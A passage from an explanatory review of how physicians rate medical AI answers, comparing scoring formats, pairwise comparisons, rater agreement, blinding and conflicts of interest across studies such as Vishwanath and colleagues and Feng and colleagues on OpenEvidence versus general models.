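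Merging levels also hides some errors. A doctor might "partially agree" that Answer C is correct because its advice on drugs and salts is right. After merging, that rating counts the same as full approval of Answer A. Researchers who plan to merge levels should check beforehand that no merged group contains both safe and dangerous answers.

### Short answers lose points

The physicians' answers in CQA-Eval averaged 106 tokens, compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. They scored 0.99 for correctness when raters judged each sentence, but only 0.78 when raters judged the whole answer, well below the models' 0.92 and 0.93.

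Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for quality, and that judging one sentence at a time prevented this. Raters may instead have marked short answers down for omissions, which can't be seen in a single sentence. The instructions defined correctness as agreement with current medical knowledge, so omissions shouldn't have counted, but we can't tell from the scores whether raters counted them anyway. The three answers to each question were also in the same batch, so a short answer may have seemed inadequate beside a long one.

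The physicians were less consistent with themselves on correctness when they rated sentences rather than whole answers, but more consistent on risks. Each rated six answers again at the end of the study. For whole answers, they repeated their verdict 97% of the time on correctness and 47% on risks. For sentences, they repeated it 86% of the time on correctness and 67% on risks. These differences are uncertain because there were only 36 repeated ratings per criterion.

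Correctness is probably best rated sentence by sentence, and relevance for the whole answer, as Bologna and colleagues recommend. Raters did not agree well on risks in either format. The researchers suggest trying a checklist of risks, so that raters would know what to look for.

### Scores or comparisons

All of these ratings are absolute. In a pairwise comparison, a rater's strictness matters much less, because a doctor who takes a point off every answer still makes the same choice. She can also express a preference between two answers that would both get a 5, so comparisons can still separate strong models whose scores are already at the top of the scale.

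But a comparison can't show whether either answer is safe. A doctor comparing Answer C, which stops the patient's intravenous nutrition too early, with Answer E, which recommends no treatment, might choose E as the less dangerous, even though it would leave the patient untreated. Answers A and B give the same good advice in different words, but the doctor has to choose one of them unless the form allows a tie.

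A model's record also depends on which models it is compared with. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons with another model and loses 40%, a balance of +20 points. If researchers add a very weak model that it always beats, its average balance rises to +60, though its answers haven't changed. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly as models are added. Four models make 6 pairs, but the 11 models in CMB-Clin would have made 55.

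One remedy is to let raters reject both answers. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) gave raters four options: one model, the other, "neutral", and "none" for when neither answer met the required standard. The "none" option identifies pairs in which both answers are bad, but it misses a bad answer paired with a good one. It is safer to ask raters for a preference and, separately, for a yes-or-no judgment on whether each answer could cause serious harm.

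### Two blinded studies with opposite results

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the first version relied on public test questions and an LLM judge. The researchers added doctors' ratings after a reviewer objected that the judge, one set of test questions and a top-scoring model all came from OpenAI.

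A few weeks later, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. The table compares the two studies but omits Google's AI search overview, which Vishwanath and colleagues included as a control.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
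| Specialised tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Questions | 100 that clinicians had put to a hospital's GPT system | 620 that physicians had put to OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 physicians, with no known matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
| Task | Score each answer from 1 to 4 | Compare two answers on a five-step scale |
| Criteria | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, completeness, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
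| Layout | Each system's own | The same for all systems |
| Agreement on single items | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20 | Weighted kappa of 0.23 to 0.38, but 0.09 for verifiability |
| Result | General models 3.52 to 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24, UpToDate 3.17 | OpenEvidence ahead on all five criteria |

Feng and colleagues report each system's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of its comparisons. For accuracy, when raters saw only the text, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Many comparisons were ties. OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 for accuracy in 45% of their comparisons, lost in 15% and tied in the other 40%.

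Agreement on single answers was low in both studies. Feng and colleagues also report 74% to 77% agreement, but they counted ratings within one step of each other as agreement. A doctor who chose "about equal" for every pair would count as agreeing with everyone who hadn't chosen "much better". Vishwanath and colleagues' raters were within one point of each other 89% to 95% of the time, on a scale with only four points.

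The raters agreed much more about whole systems. All 12 physicians in Vishwanath and colleagues' study ranked the general models above the two clinical tools. Noise within each study therefore doesn't explain why the two results conflict.

### What could explain the conflict

Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons. Clinicians may bring different questions to ChatGPT and to OpenEvidence. The other study had far fewer raters, all from one institution, who scored answers separately and without known matching by specialty. The general models might also do better with prompts tailored to each.

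The difference in questions is a plausible explanation. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the physician Adam Rodman says he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Many questions in Feng and colleagues' sample are short lookups, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a mass.

But the questions probably don't explain all of the disagreement between the two studies. Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, with a balance of +14.1 points. Vishwanath and colleagues used HealthBench questions too, but the general models did better in their study. The comparison is imperfect because physicians judged the HealthBench answers in one study and language models judged them in the other.

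Answer length affected the ratings in Feng and colleagues' study, but it can't account for OpenEvidence's lead. All three general models had a positive balance for accuracy when their answer was the longer of the two and a negative one when it was shorter. Claude's balance, for example, fell from +7.1 to −20.9. GPT-5.5's answers were shorter in 83% of its comparisons, which may have contributed to its last place. But OpenEvidence had a balance of +17.2 even when its answer was shorter. Longer answers may also contain more correct information, so the effect of length may not all be bias.

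Layout and criteria may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. In Vishwanath and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. If its overall score is the plain average of the four criteria, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three, much closer to the general models' scores. Raters could leave notes on low scores, and 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers were about OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues displayed all answers in the same layout and had no criterion for clarity, but they had two criteria about sources, which suit a tool built to cite the literature.

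A reviewer asked Vishwanath and colleagues to match the length or format of the systems' answers. They refused because layout and wordiness are part of what clinicians use. Their choice is reasonable for testing which product serves a doctor better, but a common layout is fairer for testing which system gives better medical advice.

The products had changed too. Vishwanath and colleagues used OpenEvidence through a web browser in February, and Feng and colleagues used it through a direct software connection in June. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same version number in both studies. It beat OpenEvidence by 0.38 points in one study and lost to it in the other, so newer general models can't fully explain why the results differ.

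Neither study can separate the effect of matching raters by specialty from the effect of comparing answers in pairs, because Feng and colleagues did both throughout and Vishwanath and colleagues apparently did neither. To separate them, researchers would need to give the same answers to matched and unmatched doctors, and have half of each group score the answers and the other half compare them in pairs. They could start from the questions, answers and ratings that Feng and colleagues have published. Vishwanath and colleagues have released only sample questions.

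### OpenEvidence's part in the study

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection for Feng and colleagues' study, supplied the questions, sent out the survey and paid the physicians. None of the authors works for the company. They specified the analysis in advance, and the statistician didn't know which system was which until the analysis was done.

Those precautions don't address how the raters were chosen. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 of them (1.2%) completed the survey. About half had OpenEvidence accounts, and they gave the product a balance of +33.8 for accuracy, compared with +22.6 from those without accounts. Familiarity with the product may therefore have widened its lead but didn't create it. Even the physicians without accounts chose to answer a survey from OpenEvidence, so they may not be typical of other doctors.

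OpenEvidence has in turn accused Vishwanath and colleagues of a conflict of interest. Spichak reports the company's claim that the researchers asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that it refused. The senior author, Eric Oermann, replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests under the journal's rules. The alleged conflict doesn't explain why the 12 physicians preferred the general models, since they didn't know the systems' names.

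### Specialty, region and experience

A heart specialist is more likely than a surgeon to notice that an answer about heart failure omits an important drug, which is a good reason to match raters to questions when they rate accuracy and completeness. In CLEVER, three doctors rated everything regardless of specialty, and Kocaman and colleagues think this may be why the doctors so often chose "neutral" in specialised areas. The raters in CQA-Eval included specialists in pathology, radiology and surgery, although the questions were about primary care.

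Feng and colleagues note that matching raters to questions by specialty may make ratings of clinical utility worse. A general practitioner who asks about a rare skin disease wants an answer she can act on, and a dermatologist may underestimate how much explanation that takes. Someone who would ask the question is often the best rater for usefulness, even though the best rater for accuracy is someone who already knows the answer.

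Doctors in different countries also work with different guidelines, drugs and equipment, so an answer can be right in one place and impractical in another. *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026) examined whether region and experience affect doctors' preferences. In the study, 52 physicians ranked three answers, from GPT-4, Meta AI and a physician, to patients' questions from an online forum. The average rank was 1.63 for GPT-4, 1.83 for Meta AI and 2.53 for the physician, where 1 is best.

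The study provides almost no evidence about regional differences. Its finding that Europe slightly preferred Meta AI comes from one doctor, who ranked answers to three questions. Meta AI's average rank there is 1.33 in the abstract but 1.67 in the main text. The experience groups are a little larger. Among the nine physicians with more than 15 years in practice, the AI answers had an average rank of 1.75, compared with 2.62 for the physicians' answers. Brooks and colleagues rightly ran no significance tests on such small groups, but doctors at every level of experience ranked the physicians' answers last. Those answers were informal forum replies, though, which are a low standard for human advice.

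### Blinding, order and fatigue

Blinding means hiding which system wrote an answer. Raters can still recognise a system by its style after its name is removed, as the surgeons on the oral cancer panel did almost every time with the guideline-based systems. Citations make a system especially easy to recognise, so Feng and colleagues based their main results on answers without them, and showed citations only to a separate, randomly chosen third of the raters. With citations, OpenEvidence's balance rose from +26.2 to +59.7 for verifiability and from +24.7 to +35.7 for accuracy. This may be because its citations are better or because some raters recognised the product.

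In the version without citations, OpenEvidence's largest lead was for source quality, even though the raters couldn't see the lists of sources. Some answers name guidelines in the text, and raters could have used those to judge source quality. They may also have assumed that an answer they liked had good sources, which would be a halo effect.

Knowing that an AI wrote an answer may affect clinicians' ratings less than one would expect. The news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty. They rated AI-generated advice as highly as a specialist's, and followed it at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. If this also holds for rating panels, hiding the product's name is more important than hiding that an AI wrote the answer. A doctor who uses OpenEvidence every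 day, or works for a company that sells a rival, could favour one product if she saw the names, but not if she saw only the label "AI".

Raters can also favour whichever answer they read first. Feng and colleagues, Kocaman and colleagues, and Brooks and colleagues all put answers in random order, which spreads this advantage evenly over the systems but doesn't stop raters from favouring the first answer.

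Random order also helps with fatigue. Bologna and colleagues shuffled the questions for each physician so that no group of answers always came last. Giving each rater fewer answers would help more. Feng and colleagues assigned each physician at most 18 questions, and physicians completed about 8 on average. In the Kenyan study, each family physician gave about 11,000 scores.

Raters with a light workload may still read carelessly. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study typically spent 127 seconds rating two answers on five criteria. In CQA-Eval, physicians spent almost twice as long rating one short answer on three criteria. Feng and colleagues excluded ratings that took under 10 seconds, but a doctor who spends a minute can still miss a wrong dose. Researchers can test whether raters catch such mistakes by planting an error in a few answers and reporting how many raters notice it.

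### Developers who test their own models

John Snow Labs, a company that sells medical language models, ran CLEVER to compare two of its own models with GPT-4o. The physicians didn't know which model had written which answer. When they judged summaries of medical records, they preferred the company's smaller model for factuality 47% of the time and GPT-4o 25% of the time. The abstract states that doctors preferred the small model "45% to 92% more often". The 92% appears to be the relative difference between the shares for clinical relevance, which were 48% and 25%, and not the share of comparisons that the model won.

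The physicians barely agreed with one another on factuality. When they compared the small model with GPT-4o, the single-rater intraclass correlation was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the version. Yet when each physician repeated her judgments two weeks later, about 83% were unchanged, and the intraclass correlations with her earlier ones were 0.60 to 0.93. Careless rating would have lowered both kinds of agreement. The physicians seem to have had stable but different ideas of which answer was more factual, or to have remembered some of their earlier choices. Correlations between physicians this close to zero don't support Kocaman and colleagues' description of the raters as consistent in their relative assessments.

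The paper is also unclear about how independent the raters were. It describes them as company employees in one passage and as external contractors with no previous exposure to the company's models in others. The raters also prepared the test cases they later judged.

Even when raters are blinded, a company can favour its own models by choosing the questions, the criteria and the models they are compared with. One of CLEVER's three criteria was conciseness, and Kocaman and colleagues acknowledge that their models' advantage there may come from training that focused on brevity. They suggest using independent audit teams in future. Such a team should choose the questions and criteria before it sees any answers, recruit the raters itself and publish every rating.
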